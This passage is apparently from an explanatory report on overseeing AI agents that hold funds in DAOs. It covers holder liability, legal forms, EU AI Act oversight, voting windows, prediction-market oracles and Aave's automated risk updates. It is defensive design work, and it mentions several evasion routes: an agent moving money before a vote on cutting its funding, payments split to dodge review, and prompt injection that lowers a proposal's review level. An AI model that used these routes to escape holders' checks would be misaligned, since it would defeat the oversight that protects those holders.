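The difference could be very large for a small holder. Suppose the agent in the example organisation publishes private information about thousands of people, and a court awards them $3 million. The treasury can pay $2 million. If the organisation is a general partnership, the claimants could try to recover the other $1 million from any partner. Someone with 100 tokens, worth $1,000, could in principle owe all of it and would then have to seek contributions from the other partners. In practice the claimants would probably pursue the largest holder, who is easier to find and has money.

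This gives holders another reason not to vote, besides their small stake in each decision. On the CFTC's theory, a holder who ignores every proposal is safer from liability than one who reads them carefully and votes. Software that votes automatically could increase its owner's risk, because it might cast hundreds of votes a month on proposals the owner had never seen. Each vote could be evidence of participation, though courts do not appear to have decided whether automatic votes count as such.

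### Laws that give DAOs a legal form

Several legislatures have given DAOs a way to avoid the partnership problem. Wyoming has let them register as limited liability companies since 2021, and Utah and the Marshall Islands have passed laws of their own. In 2024 Wyoming added a second form, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups with at least 100 members. Such an association can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It may run a business and pay members reasonably for their work, including voting, but it may not pay them dividends. Token holders of Uniswap, an exchange service, voted to adopt this form in 2025.

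With limited liability, the small holder in the example would lose at most the $1,000 invested. The people whose data the agent published would be $1 million short of full compensation. They would recover even less if the agent had already spent or lost the treasury, because the defendant they could identify and sue would have no money. Limited liability does not protect a holder who personally breaks the law, such as by voting for a payment they know is part of a fraud.

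These laws also do not settle when an AI agent's act counts as the organisation's own. The question is fairly easy to answer when token holders approved the exact payment that caused the harm, but harder when they approved a monthly budget and the agent chose the payment, or when someone with access to the agent's programs changed them without a vote.

### Delaware's proposal

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, is considering a legal form for companies run by AI agents. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), a draft bill would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" as part of a 30-month trial. An AI agent would make the company's business decisions without routine human supervision. The company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and it could sue and be sued.

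Each company would have one member, a person or an organisation, who would have to keep it adequately funded. This duty is meant to prevent an empty treasury, but its effectiveness would depend on what counts as adequate. The member would generally not be liable for the company's debts, except in cases of fraud, deliberate lawbreaking, or allowing activities that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose.

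Supporters argue that a legal identity would make an agent's actions traceable and give injured people someone to sue. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the protection for members too generous and the case for it underdeveloped. On 26 October 2026, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and the industry's role in the plan. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on such state projects. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. The bill had not been introduced by then, and legislators were expected to take it up in 2027.

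The plan does not depend on token voting, but a DAO with legal status might be able to serve as the single member. Its token holders would then have two layers of protection, one from the DAO and one from the company it owned. The exception for what the member "should have known" would be hard to apply. If five of 6,110 holders outvoted the rest and let the agent stray from its purpose, a court would have to decide whether the DAO as a whole knew what it was allowing. The public record of the vote would at least show what the proposal said and which accounts supported it.

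### Could a token vote count as human oversight?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applicants. This requirement would almost certainly not apply to Botto or to an agent that only buys data and computing time. It could well apply to an agent that decided which members of the public received loans from a DAO's treasury.

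Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

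No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether a token vote can meet these requirements. Going by their wording, a vote alone seems unlikely to be enough. A voting contract cannot verify whether an account belongs to a trained person, an untrained one or a piece of software, and the owner may sell the tokens the next day. A vote can also take far too long to stop a system that is refusing loans unlawfully. Botto's process takes at least ten days from the start of formal debate to a result. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It is not clear that a large majority of tokens would satisfy that rule.

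The best counterargument is that Article 14 requires oversight measures proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, but does not prescribe a particular organisational structure. Token holders could elect trained overseers to perform the legal duty, pay them from the treasury and vote to replace them.

For this to work, the overseers would need to be able to stop the agent immediately without a vote, and token holders could not be allowed to outvote them and restart an unsafe system. Many DAOs exist to avoid giving a few people that kind of power. But withholding it also carries a risk, as Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with decentralised systems.

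The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending.

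## Voting periods, delays and objection windows

Token votes are deliberately slow. Each stage gives holders time to act, for example to read the proposal, respond to a late vote or withdraw their money. An AI agent can spend money in seconds, so an organisation that governs one also has to decide which of the agent's actions can wait for a vote.

### From first notice to execution

A delay before voting helps prevent a few holders from passing a proposal before anyone else has seen it. The delay is one day in OpenZeppelin's guide, and Botto allows a week for debate. Han and colleagues write that most DAOs also require proposers to post a draft on a public forum for a set time, though proposers often don't have to act on the comments.

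A voting period keeps decisions from being made only by whoever happens to be online. Lido, a service that pools its customers' ether, gave token holders 24 hours to vote when it launched in December 2020. It later moved to three days and, in March 2025, to five. Lido explains that delegates wanted more time to review proposals and that participation had dropped from 88.4 million tokens in the last quarter of 2023 to 63.5 million a year later. That is close to the quorum of 50 million, which votes often clear by only a few million, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*. Extra time may help, but participation fell even though Lido had already extended the period from 24 hours to three days.

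Running totals are usually public, so even in a long voting period a large holder can wait until the last minute and then cast a decisive vote that nobody has time to answer. Lido's *Moving To Two-Phase Voting* describes the organisation's remedy. Holders can vote either way for the first 72 hours, but for the last 48 they can only vote against the proposal or switch from supporting it to opposing it.

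Suppose a proposal in the example organisation has 60,000 votes for and 100,000 against, and the largest holder adds 120,000 in favour just before the 72 hours end. Under an ordinary deadline, the proposal passes by 180,000 to 100,000. Under Lido's rule, opponents have two more days to gather another 80,000 votes, which would take three of the nine holders who have 30,000 tokens each.

Lido's rule protects only against late swings in favour of a proposal. An opponent can still wait until the final minute of the last 48 hours to vote, when supporters can no longer respond. This is reasonable when rejection is the safe outcome, as it is for most requests to spend money, but less so when the proposal is to cut an agent's budget or switch it off, because rejection leaves the agent running. Another remedy is to extend the vote for both sides. An optional module in OpenZeppelin's software does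 this when a proposal reaches its quorum close to the deadline, so that opponents who were relying on low turnout still have time to vote.

The timelock follows the vote and gives members time to leave and programmers a last chance to check the code. Lido's *Governance Stack* lists a minimum timelock of three days for changes to the service itself, followed by another 24 hours before anyone can execute them. Including the five days of voting, such a change takes at least nine days.

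An emergency pause guards against continuing harm during those nine days. It lets a few people, or an automatic rule, stop part of the system immediately, and voters then decide what to do next.

### When silence means yes

With an objection window, a proposal takes effect unless enough token holders oppose it, so it passes if nobody takes part, whereas in an ordinary vote it would fail.

Lido uses an objection window for routine decisions, which had struggled to attract enough votes. Under the rules in Lido's *Guide to Easy Track*, a proposal, called a motion, passes unless holders of 0.5 per cent of all Lido's governance tokens object within 72 hours. That is 5 million tokens, a tenth of the quorum for an ordinary vote. Only approved committees and companies can start a motion, typically to top up a grants budget or to let one of the companies that run Lido's computers handle more ether.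 After the 72 hours, anyone can put the motion into effect, and holders can still object until someone does.

In the example organisation, 0.5 per cent is 5,000 tokens. Fifty small holders could stop a payment together, and any of the ten large holders could stop it alone. Five large holders are enough to approve a payment in an ordinary vote, but under an objection window one of them could block every payment, perhaps because that holder owns a rival supplier. The organisation could limit the damage by sending blocked payments to an ordinary vote.

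Lido allows no more than 20 open motions at a time. The example agent makes 30 payments a day, so a 72-hour window would leave 90 motions open at once. Lido's limit would restrict the agent to fewer than seven payments a day. The agent could avoid this by putting several payments into one motion. Lido permits this for payments to its reward programmes but warns that disagreement over one payment will block the rest. Bundling also makes a bad payment easier to miss among good ones.

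Lido created another weakness when it lengthened its ordinary votes to five days but left Easy Track motions at three. A motion can now start up to two days after an ordinary vote and still take effect first. Lido knowingly accepted this. The text of the change on Goverland, a governance website, lists two safeguards: only trusted parties can start motions, and an "Emergency Brakes" control can pause Easy Track entirely.

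Those safeguards would be weaker if an AI agent could start motions. Suppose holders begin a five-day vote on Monday to cut the agent's funding. On Tuesday the agent files a motion to move the money elsewhere, and that motion takes effect on Friday, a day before the vote ends. The organisation could prevent this by freezing the agent's motions whenever a vote about the agent is open.

### UMA's challenge process

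UMA uses the same principle to settle questions of fact. It runs an oracle, a service that supplies smart contracts with information about events outside the blockchain. Its biggest user is Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on elections, sports and other events. After an event, someone has to report the result to the contract.

According to Polymarket, a proposer posts an answer with a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to challenge it. If nobody does, the answer stands and the winning bets pay out. A challenge starts a new round with a new answer, and a second challenge sends the question to a vote of people who hold UMA's token. Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours for debate and about 48 more for the vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found that the typical case ended 2.8 to 3.7 days after the second challenge, depending on the contract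 version.

Anyone who challenges an answer must put up a bond of the same size. Whoever turns out to be right gets their own bond back plus half of the other side's, so successfully challenging a wrong answer earns $375. Lido pays nothing to people who object to a motion.

Until August 2025, anyone could propose an answer on Polymarket. In *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), UMA complained of wrong answers from newcomers, some of whom had been encouraged by people who then challenged them to win the bond. It restricted proposals to a list of approved accounts, though anyone can still challenge an answer. To qualify, an account needed at least 20 proposals in the previous three months and an accuracy above 95 per cent. The 37 accounts that qualified had been 99.7 per cent accurate, against 85.8 per cent for everyone else, but this comparison exaggerates the difference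 because UMA chose them for their accuracy over the same three months.

The two-hour limit on challenges is no longer fixed. According to UMA, its developer, Risk Labs, now runs software that flags doubtful answers, and Risk Labs staff decide how long to keep the challenge period open. This gives people more time to check the answers that most need it, but they have to trust one company to decide which those are.

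### What a low dispute rate means

People challenge very few answers. UMA put the rate at about 1.3 per cent in August 2025. Nechepurenko's count runs to the end of November 2025, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to the start of September 2026.

| Answers counted | Proposed | Disputed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, to November 2025 | 159,447 | 1,604 | 1.0% |
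| Newest contracts only, August to November 2025 | 55,132 | 144 | 0.26% |
| All, to September 2026 | 2,123,464 | 4,334 | 0.20% |

Only the newest contracts in the second row support an approved list, but Nechepurenko could not establish that the list caused the lower rate. Token holders decide only a small share of disputes, since just 253 of the 1,604 were challenges to a replacement answer, the step that can lead to a vote.

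A low dispute rate could mean that nearly all the answers are right, or that hardly anyone checks them. The official results don't show which is true, because an answer that nobody challenges becomes the official result. Nechepurenko found that between 99.8 and 99.9 per cent of first answers matched the final answer in September, October and November 2025, but with so few challenges, the figure would have been almost as high if many of them had been wrong.

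Most answers on Polymarket are probably right, because each question has people who would lose money if the wrong side won, which gives them a strong incentive to object. An AI agent's $100 payment to a supplier has no comparable group, because the cost is spread across 6,110 token holders, most of whom lose a cent.

A reward for successful challenges could make up for this, but it works less well as the proposer becomes more accurate. If one answer in 100 is wrong, checking an answer earns $3.75 on average. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it earns less than 38 cents, and people who check only for the reward will probably stop. After an agent has behaved well for a year, fewer people could therefore be checking it when it makes its first serious mistake.

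### AI proposers

UMA has tested whether an AI could post the answers. Its first attempt, in about 2024, was right 60 per cent of the time. UMA reported in *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) that a successor, the Optimistic Truth Bot, was right about 78 per cent of the time across all questions, and about 95 per cent of the time excluding early and ambiguous cases.

According to UMA (2025), one of the bot's programs sends questions about prices or sports scores to a model that writes a short script to fetch the figure from a database, and sends the rest to a model that searches the web. Another program then checks the answer and rejects it if Polymarket's prices imply at least 85 per cent confidence in the opposite result. In mid-2025 the bot only made recommendations alongside human proposers, and it began work on a question only after a person had proposed an answer. Its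 accuracy therefore depended partly on people having judged that the evidence was ready, and on bettors having already moved prices to reflect that evidence.

If an AI with 95 per cent accuracy posted 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong. At the overall rate in the table, people would challenge two. They would surely challenge more once they noticed the errors, but to catch all 50 they would need to challenge at least 25 times as many.

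The alternative is to let the AI answer only when it is likely to be right. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three language models the same news sources and asked them to settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Combining their separate answers, with more weight on confident ones, gave 83.4 per cent accuracy, only one percentage point better than the best single model. All three agreed with high confidence on 47 per cent of the questions, and they were right on 97.9 per cent of those. Kota proposes sending the rest to people.

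Letting the models debate lowered their accuracy to about 76 per cent, because models that were confidently wrong persuaded others to abandon correct answers. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so combining them helped little. Kota used small or older models, and current ones would probably score higher, but shared mistakes remain a concern for any organisation that relies on several AIs to check each other.

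AI may be more useful after someone has objected than before. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. The best model agreed with UMA in 89.6 per cent of cases. This doesn't show that the model was correct that often, because token holders can be wrong, as critics say they were in a March 2025 vote. The models were poor at predicting which questions people would dispute. The best was right 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50, so an organisation could not rely on such a model to identify in advance which proposals need a longer window.

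### How many proposals go unread

An objection window protects holders only if someone reads the proposal before the window closes. Suppose the example agent files 30 proposals a day, each with a three-day window, and ten people watch it, each with a 10 per cent chance of reading a particular proposal on any given day. Over three days, the ten watchers have 30 chances between them to read it, so the probability that nobody does is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent.

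If the agent files ten times as many proposals and the watchers read no more than before, each watcher's chance of reading a particular proposal falls to 1 per cent. The probability that none of the 30 watchers reads it is then 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent.

| Proposals filed per day | Chance per watcher per day | Never read | Unread from each day's filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 4% | About 1 |
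| 300 | 1% | 74% | About 222 |

This calculation assumes that the 30 chances are independent, so that whether one person reads a proposal today does not affect whether anyone reads it at another time. But real watchers take the same holidays, follow the same alerts and skip the same small payments. If all ten always read the same proposals, they cover no more than one watcher would, and 73 per cent of proposals go unread even when there are only 30 proposals a day.

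Watchers can also do better than chance by dividing the work. If each took a different tenth of the day's 30 proposals, they would read them all on the first day, with less reading in total. This barely helps at 300 proposals a day, because the ten watchers in the example read only 90 a day between them, so at least 210 would go unread however they shared the list. A longer window would not help either, because more proposals would be open at once and each would get less attention per day.

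Software could read all 300, though ten copies of the same model would probably miss the same flaws. A small holder who finds a bad payment still has to persuade 49 others to object before the window closes.

### Acting first and voting later

Even a three-day window is too long for some of an agent's work. A supplier may hold a price for only a few minutes, and a trading agent that had to wait three days to make each trade would be useless. But if the agent can act without waiting, any vote on a bad payment comes after the money has been sent and can't be recovered.

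One way to avoid voting delays is an advance mandate, in which token holders vote once on limits and the agent acts immediately within them. For example, they might let it spend up to $3,000 a day, in payments of no more than $200 each, to suppliers on a list. This requires a smart contract to enforce the limits and workable criteria for judging which payments are low-risk.

A mandate limits losses but does not prevent them. If an attacker gained control of the agent and could make it spend its full allowance, the loss would reach $27,000 over the nine days needed to withdraw the mandate. A pause on the first day would keep the loss to $3,000. It makes sense to let one trusted person stop the agent and to require a vote to restart it, because a mistaken pause usually only delays the agent's work. The exception is an agent with borrowed money or open trades, which could lose heavily if it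 stopped halfway.

Polymarket's contracts give administrators such powers, but administrators have rarely used them. Nechepurenko counted 17 uses of the pause and flag controls and ten other administrative actions across 185,550 questions. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes another control in a newer version, a reversible pause that applies before anyone has posted an answer.

Holders can also review payments afterwards, and a random sample can be enough to spot a pattern. If 5 per cent of the agent's 900 monthly payments are improper, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one payment that month is improper, the chance is less than 7 per cent. Later review is therefore a good way to catch steady overspending, but the limit on each payment matters more against a single theft.

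### Dual governance and the right to leave

At Lido, the people who vote are often not the people at risk, although all these time limits are based on the assumption that they are. Holders of Lido's governance token, LDO, control a service that looks after other people's ether. Customers receive a different token, stETH, in return for their deposits, and stETH used to give them no say in Lido's decisions. In June 2025 LDO holders voted for dual governance, which lets customers delay a decision and withdraw their ether before it takes effect.

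Lido's customers object by locking stETH in a contract. *LIP-28*, the proposal for the system, sets thresholds at 1 and 10 per cent of the ether deposited with the service.

| Share of deposits locked in opposition | Effect on decisions that LDO holders have passed |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | They can take effect after the usual minimum of four days |
| From 1% to 10% | The delay grows from 5 to 45 days |
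| Above 10% | None can take effect until the objectors have withdrawn their ether |

The delay rises linearly with opposition between the two thresholds, according to Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance*, so opposition of 5.5 per cent would mean a delay of about 25 days. During this time, customers can withdraw their opposition by unlocking their stETH, and LDO holders can cancel the decision.

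Customers can delay a decision but cannot veto it. Lido describes a cooldown after the delay, during which pending decisions can go ahead even if more than 1 per cent of stETH is still locked in opposition. If more than 10 per cent is locked, LDO holders can go ahead once the objectors have left. The restraint on LDO holders is the prospect of losing a tenth of the deposits from which the service earns its fees. Buterin said the system "isn't perfect" but valued it as an independent layer of protection against especially harmful decisions.

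The long delays can hold up a repair as well as a harmful change. Above 10 per cent, the block applies to every pending decision under the system, including ones that nobody opposes.

An organisation whose AI agent managed customers' savings could adopt the same rules. If customers had deposited $50 million, those holding $500,000 of it could delay a decision to let the agent trade with borrowed money, and everyone would have time to withdraw before the borrowing began. But the delay applies only to new decisions. If the agent already had permission to borrow, it could lose the deposits in an afternoon without triggering a delay. The right to withdraw also doesn't help people who have no deposit, such as someone whose personal data the agent has published.

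## Deciding which proposals count as low-risk

An organisation has to decide which actions are safe enough before it lets its agent act without a vote or lets software vote for its holders. It does this by setting its own criteria for low-risk proposals, which don't need individual review. These criteria also determine who makes each decision. In the example organisation, five large holders can pass a $20,000 payment in an ordinary vote. If the criteria class the payment as low-risk, the agent may be able to make it alone, and holders who dislike it can only try to change the criteria.

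### Four levels of review

The example organisation could sort its agent's decisions like this:

| Who decides | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent alone, within fixed limits | Paying an approved supplier $100 for data |
| Standing rules that cast holders' votes | Paying $2,000 to a supplier the agent has used for a year |
| Holders, in an ordinary vote | Signing a $50,000 contract with a new supplier |
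| Holders, with a two-thirds majority or a named person's signature | Raising the agent's spending limits |

Nobody has to review a payment that is within the agent's limits or that standing rules approve. Holders choose their own standing rules and can switch them off, but the same limits apply to everyone. Requiring a signature provides a check even if someone has bought enough tokens to win the vote. Signers can also block legitimate proposals, so it makes sense to require a signature for only a few decisions.

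Aave, the lending service, sorts its decisions in a similar way. TokenLogic's *[ARFC] Governance Framework v2* (2026) is a draft that one of Aave's contractors published for comment in July. It describes appointed managers, called stewards, who can change certain settings within limits without a vote. An ordinary proposal takes 13 days and needs two votes, one on Snapshot and one on the blockchain. For 11 listed topics, Aave's contractors can skip the Snapshot vote and finish in as little as five days. Changes to the voting system itself need a ten-day vote, a higher quorum, a wider margin and a seven-day timelock. Aave's framework has nothing like standing rules.

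### What makes a proposal low-risk

The amount is the easiest criterion to apply, because a smart contract can read it. It is less useful for changes to settings, where a small change can matter more than a large one. Aave's stewards can double the cap on deposits of an asset, but they can change the share of its value that people may borrow against by only half a percentage point at a time. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* (2026), from a firm that advises Aave on risk, explains that changes to the borrowing limit have a larger effect on existing loans.

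Whether a decision can be reversed depends on its effects. An organisation can restore a setting in minutes, but it can't recover money that left while the setting was wrong. Aave therefore has a steward who can freeze a market immediately, though only a vote can lift the freeze. A freeze blocks new deposits and loans but lets people repay and withdraw.

Novelty matters because past experience is of little use in judging something new. Aave takes 13 days to list an asset for the first time, but as little as five days to add it to another of its markets. The example organisation could likewise review the first payment to each supplier and let later ones through without review. A dishonest supplier could get around this by making a few honest sales first.

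A proposal's risk also depends on who benefits. Aave has a steward that exchanges one token for another, and the proceeds always go back to the treasury. ENS, the Ethereum Name Service, lets an appointed manager make routine transfers to the DAO's own timelock without a separate proposal. Such transfers are safer than payments to outsiders. A contract can check a destination against an approved list, but it can't detect whether large holders secretly own the account.

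A proposal that changes the rules should never count as low-risk, however little it costs. Raising the agent's limit from $200 to $20,000 per payment spends nothing, so a test based on the amount spent would let it through, and every later payment would then face a weaker check.

### Comparing the loss with the cost of review

A simple test is whether reviewing a proposal would cost more than it could be expected to save. If *p* is the chance that a proposal is bad, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of reviewing it, the organisation should skip the review when

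*p* × *L* < *c*

Suppose a $500 payment has a 1 per cent chance of being a total loss, and a review costs $40 of someone's time. The expected loss is $5, so the review costs at least eight times what it saves on average. At the same risk, a review becomes worthwhile for payments above $4,000, or above $5,000 if reviewers miss one bad payment in five.

The answer also depends on how many people review each proposal. If 100 holders each spent $40 worth of time before voting, the vote would cost $4,000 and be worth holding only for payments above $400,000, a fifth of the treasury. For smaller payments, paying one reviewer would be cheaper, if holders trusted that person.

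### Splitting a large payment into small ones

The test fails when someone exploits it, because the 1 per cent figure describes payments made by people who aren't trying to get past the rule. Someone who learns that $500 payments skip review can submit 200 bad ones and take $100,000, although a single payment of that size would have gone to a vote. The organisation would have expected to lose $1,000 on the 200 payments, less than the $8,000 it would have cost to review them all.

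A cumulative cap limits the total paid without review. If the cap is $5,000 a week, taking $100,000 would need 20 weeks. The cap has to cover all recipients together, because a supplier could easily get around separate caps by opening new accounts. It should also apply to any seven-day period. If it reset every Monday, someone could take $5,000 late on Sunday night and another $5,000 a few minutes later.

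A contract that checks only the current transaction can limit each payment but not the total, so the contract also has to keep track of past payments. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a permission as a rule that allows or denies a transaction depending on the agent, the transaction and the current state of the blockchain.

Minimum intervals between actions give people time to notice one action before the next happens. They suit changes to settings better than payments, since the example agent couldn't make 30 payments a day if it had to wait that long between them.

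Random audits are cheap by comparison. Checking 5 per cent of payments costs an average of $2 per payment. Someone making only bad $500 payments would make about 20 of them, worth $10,000, before an auditor checked one. Under the weekly cap, that would take two weeks. The organisation should choose which payments to audit after the agent has made them, so that neither the agent nor the supplier can know in advance which ones will be checked.

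With these controls in place, the organisation can apply the test to unreviewed payments as a category instead of to each one. It needs to estimate how much money someone could take out before anyone noticed, and how likely someone is to try.

### Aave's risk stewards

Aave has let appointed managers change some settings within limits since May 2023. *[ARFC] Aave V3 Caps update Framework*, an early proposal for the system, argued that cap changes might not need a delay because of their "non-damaging effects". Two advisory firms, Gauntlet and Chaos Labs, would have to sign each change, and token holders could withdraw the permission at any time. In Chaos Labs and Gauntlet's *[ARFC] BGD. Risk Steward Phase 2*, the firms counted more than 65 changes that would otherwise have gone through a full governance cycle.

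By mid-2026 the stewards could change many more settings. TokenLogic lists these limits, among others:

| Setting | Largest single change | Minimum wait between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on deposits and loans | 100% of the current cap | 72 hours |
| Share of collateral's value that people can borrow | 0.5 percentage points | 72 hours |
| Base interest rate | 1 percentage point | 72 hours |
| Price limit on tokens such as wstETH | 5% of the current limit | 72 hours |

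LlamaRisk has proposed cutting the wait for caps and interest rates from 72 hours to 36. It had been setting caps close to actual use to limit Aave's exposure, so the longer wait blocked healthy growth when demand rose suddenly.

These limits restrict each increase but not the total. A steward who doubled a cap every 72 hours could do so ten times in 27 days, raising it 1,024-fold. With a 36-hour interval, this would take less than two weeks. Nothing suggests that anyone has tried this, but stewards do use the full allowance for a single change. LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026), for example, recommended doubling one cap from 13.6 million to 27.2 million tokens.

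Some of Aave's other stewards do have overall limits. The steward that pays approved recipients from the treasury can't exceed a budget the DAO sets, and the one that sets interest rates on GHO, Aave's own currency, can't raise them above 25 per cent a year, however many steps it takes.

*Risk Stewards*, a proposal for changing settings on Venus, another lending service, would combine limits with delays. A cap change of up to 50 per cent would take effect immediately, and a larger one would wait six hours. Stewards would have to leave 24 hours between changes to a cap. Every change to an interest-rate model would wait six hours. A delay makes large changes possible without a vote, but it helps only if someone is watching during those six hours.

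Aave also let software make some of these changes. Chaos Labs ran programs called risk oracles, which calculated new settings off the blockchain. As *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* describes, contracts owned by the DAO checked each update against limits on its size and timing before applying it. For caps, *Caps AGRS activation on Base/Avalanche* limited changes to 30 per cent every three days and left out two tokens whose caps followed no regular pattern. By May 2025, according to Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025), the software had made 140 changes on three blockchains. An organisation would need a similar arrangement for an AI agent, with token holders setting the limits and software acting inside them, although the risk oracles were not language models deciding what to do.

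### The liquidations of March 2026

On 10 March 2026 one of these automatic updates made Aave undervalue some borrowers' collateral, and those borrowers lost part of it. The collateral was wstETH, a version of Lido's stETH that becomes more valuable as it earns rewards. If a borrower's collateral falls too far in value relative to the loan, Aave lets other people repay some of the loan and take collateral at a discount, a process called liquidation.

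To stop anyone from inflating the price of wstETH and borrowing too much against it, Aave limits the exchange rate it will accept between wstETH and stETH. It takes a past rate, adds the most growth that could plausibly have happened since, and ignores anything higher. The calculation needs a stored rate and the date of that rate. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains how the two came apart:

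1. The stored rate was 1.1572, and the software wanted to replace it with 1.2282, the rate from seven days earlier.
2. A contract allowed the stored rate to rise by only 3 per cent every three days, so the software could raise it only to 1.1919.
3. No such limit applied to the date, which the software set to seven days earlier as planned.
4. Aave added seven days' growth to a rate that was far too low, and got a maximum of about 1.1939. The market rate was about 1.228.

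Aave therefore valued wstETH about 2.85 per cent too low. This triggered the liquidation of 34 accounts whose owners had borrowed close to the maximum. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH of collateral, worth some $26 million, mostly in exchange for repaying loans, and made about 499 ether in profit. Rekt's *Aave* reports that the update took effect one block after the software submitted it, with no human review.

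The safety limit was part of the cause. Without it, the software would have stored 1.2282 with the matching date, and the maximum would have stayed above the market rate. Chaos Labs' follow-up to the *Post-Mortem* says that nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year. In a normal week the rate would have needed to rise by less than 0.1 per cent, but it now needed to rise by 6.1 per cent, more than the limit allowed in one step. The example agent could similarly lose a deposit it had paid on a contract if its daily limit then blocked the rest of the payment.

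Chaos Labs stopped new borrowing of wstETH almost entirely, and the stewards corrected the stored rate by hand. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed refunding borrowers about 513 ether from the treasury. Recoveries, including some from people who had profited, reduced the expected net cost to about 317 ether. LlamaRisk (2026) later put borrowers' losses at $1.03 million and said the price had stayed too low for more than four hours.

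Chaos Labs called the incident a narrow edge case in a system that had made thousands of safe updates. But even a rare failure can justify checking every update. If the software had made 5,000 updates, a single $1 million loss would average $200 per update, so a check that cost less than that and caught the error would have saved money. However, someone applying the expected-loss test the day before the incident would have seen a perfect record and might have put the expected loss near zero.

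An automatic check would have cost far less than $200. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a reply to the one from Chaos Labs, noted that this was the first update from a newly deployed program and that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the error. LlamaRisk also proposed asking what would happen if a program made the most extreme update its limits allowed. For a new agent, that question is more useful than past averages because the agent has no record. But the reviewer would have to consider all the settings together, including any without limits, because the harm in March came from how two settings interacted.

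LlamaRisk was not neutral, since it advised Aave alongside Chaos Labs, used its reply to ask for a role in approving updates, and took over the work when Chaos Labs left in April. But both firms agree on what went wrong technically, and LlamaRisk's complaint that outsiders couldn't inspect the software's code applies to any agent whose reasoning happens off the blockchain.

Chaos Labs had planned to make the software reject any update that set the maximum below the current rate plus a margin for growth. Instead, its risk oracles stopped publishing in April, and Aave Labs and LlamaRisk took over managing the settings by hand. Both had to sign each change.

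LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* (2026) proposed bringing back automation for a group of bond-like tokens, with the inputs and every change recorded on the blockchain. To protect borrowers, the software could lower a token's price only by a limited amount at a time, since a fall can trigger liquidations. It could raise the price without a limit on the step. A mistaken rise would put lenders at risk because people could borrow more than their collateral was worth, although the proposed formula keeps the price from exceeding what the token will pay at maturity. In the summer of 2026, LlamaRisk reported that the contracts were on Ethereum but that a vote to activate them was still to come.

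### Who does the sorting

Fixed code gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read the criteria in advance. Xia and colleagues note that people can prove that a rule-based program follows its specification (formal verification), but that current methods can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. But people can design proposals to fit published criteria, as with the 200 payments of $500. Code also misses context that nobody thought to include. In March, Aave's contracts accepted the update because each value passed its own check, and no check compared the resulting price limit with the market.

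The proposer may know the context best but has an interest in choosing the quickest route. TokenLogic filed its refund proposal under Aave's shorter process, which skips the Snapshot vote. One forum member called the request reasonable but asked what entitled TokenLogic to use that route for a payment from the treasury. Holders would still vote on the blockchain, so TokenLogic's choice removed only one of two votes. A proposer who could avoid every vote by choosing the category would have far more power. TokenLogic's later framework lists the topics that qualify, but people could easily disagree about what entries such as "Funding Updates" and "Technical Maintenance" cover.

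A committee can ask questions and notice that ten small proposals belong together. But it may have interests of its own, and its members can deadlock. When Aave Labs and LlamaRisk took joint control of the stewards' settings, a forum member asked what would happen if they disagreed. LlamaRisk answered that it would make recommendations and Aave Labs would review their technical safety, but it didn't describe a way to break a deadlock. A committee would also struggle to sort 30 payments a day, but it could review the categories each month and leave the payments to code.

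A language model could compare each proposal with earlier ones and detect a large payment that someone had split up. But a proposer could use prompt injection to get a lower level of review, and the model may classify the same proposal differently on two occasions. Algithami suggests a standard record of how each policy decision was made, so that others can audit it. The record would show which criteria the model applied and what information it used. It would be less useful for explaining why the model classified a particular payment as routine, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

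A model is probably safest to use if it can send a proposal to a higher level of review but never to a lower one. If fixed code has cleared a $150 payment, the model could still refer it to holders because the supplier's account is a day old. An attacker who fooled the model would then gain nothing beyond what the code already allowed. The drawback is false alarms. If the model wrongly referred 5 per cent of the example agent's payments, holders would face about 45 unnecessary votes a month, and an attacker could add more by submitting harmless proposals that looked suspicious.

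## Standing rules that vote for the holder

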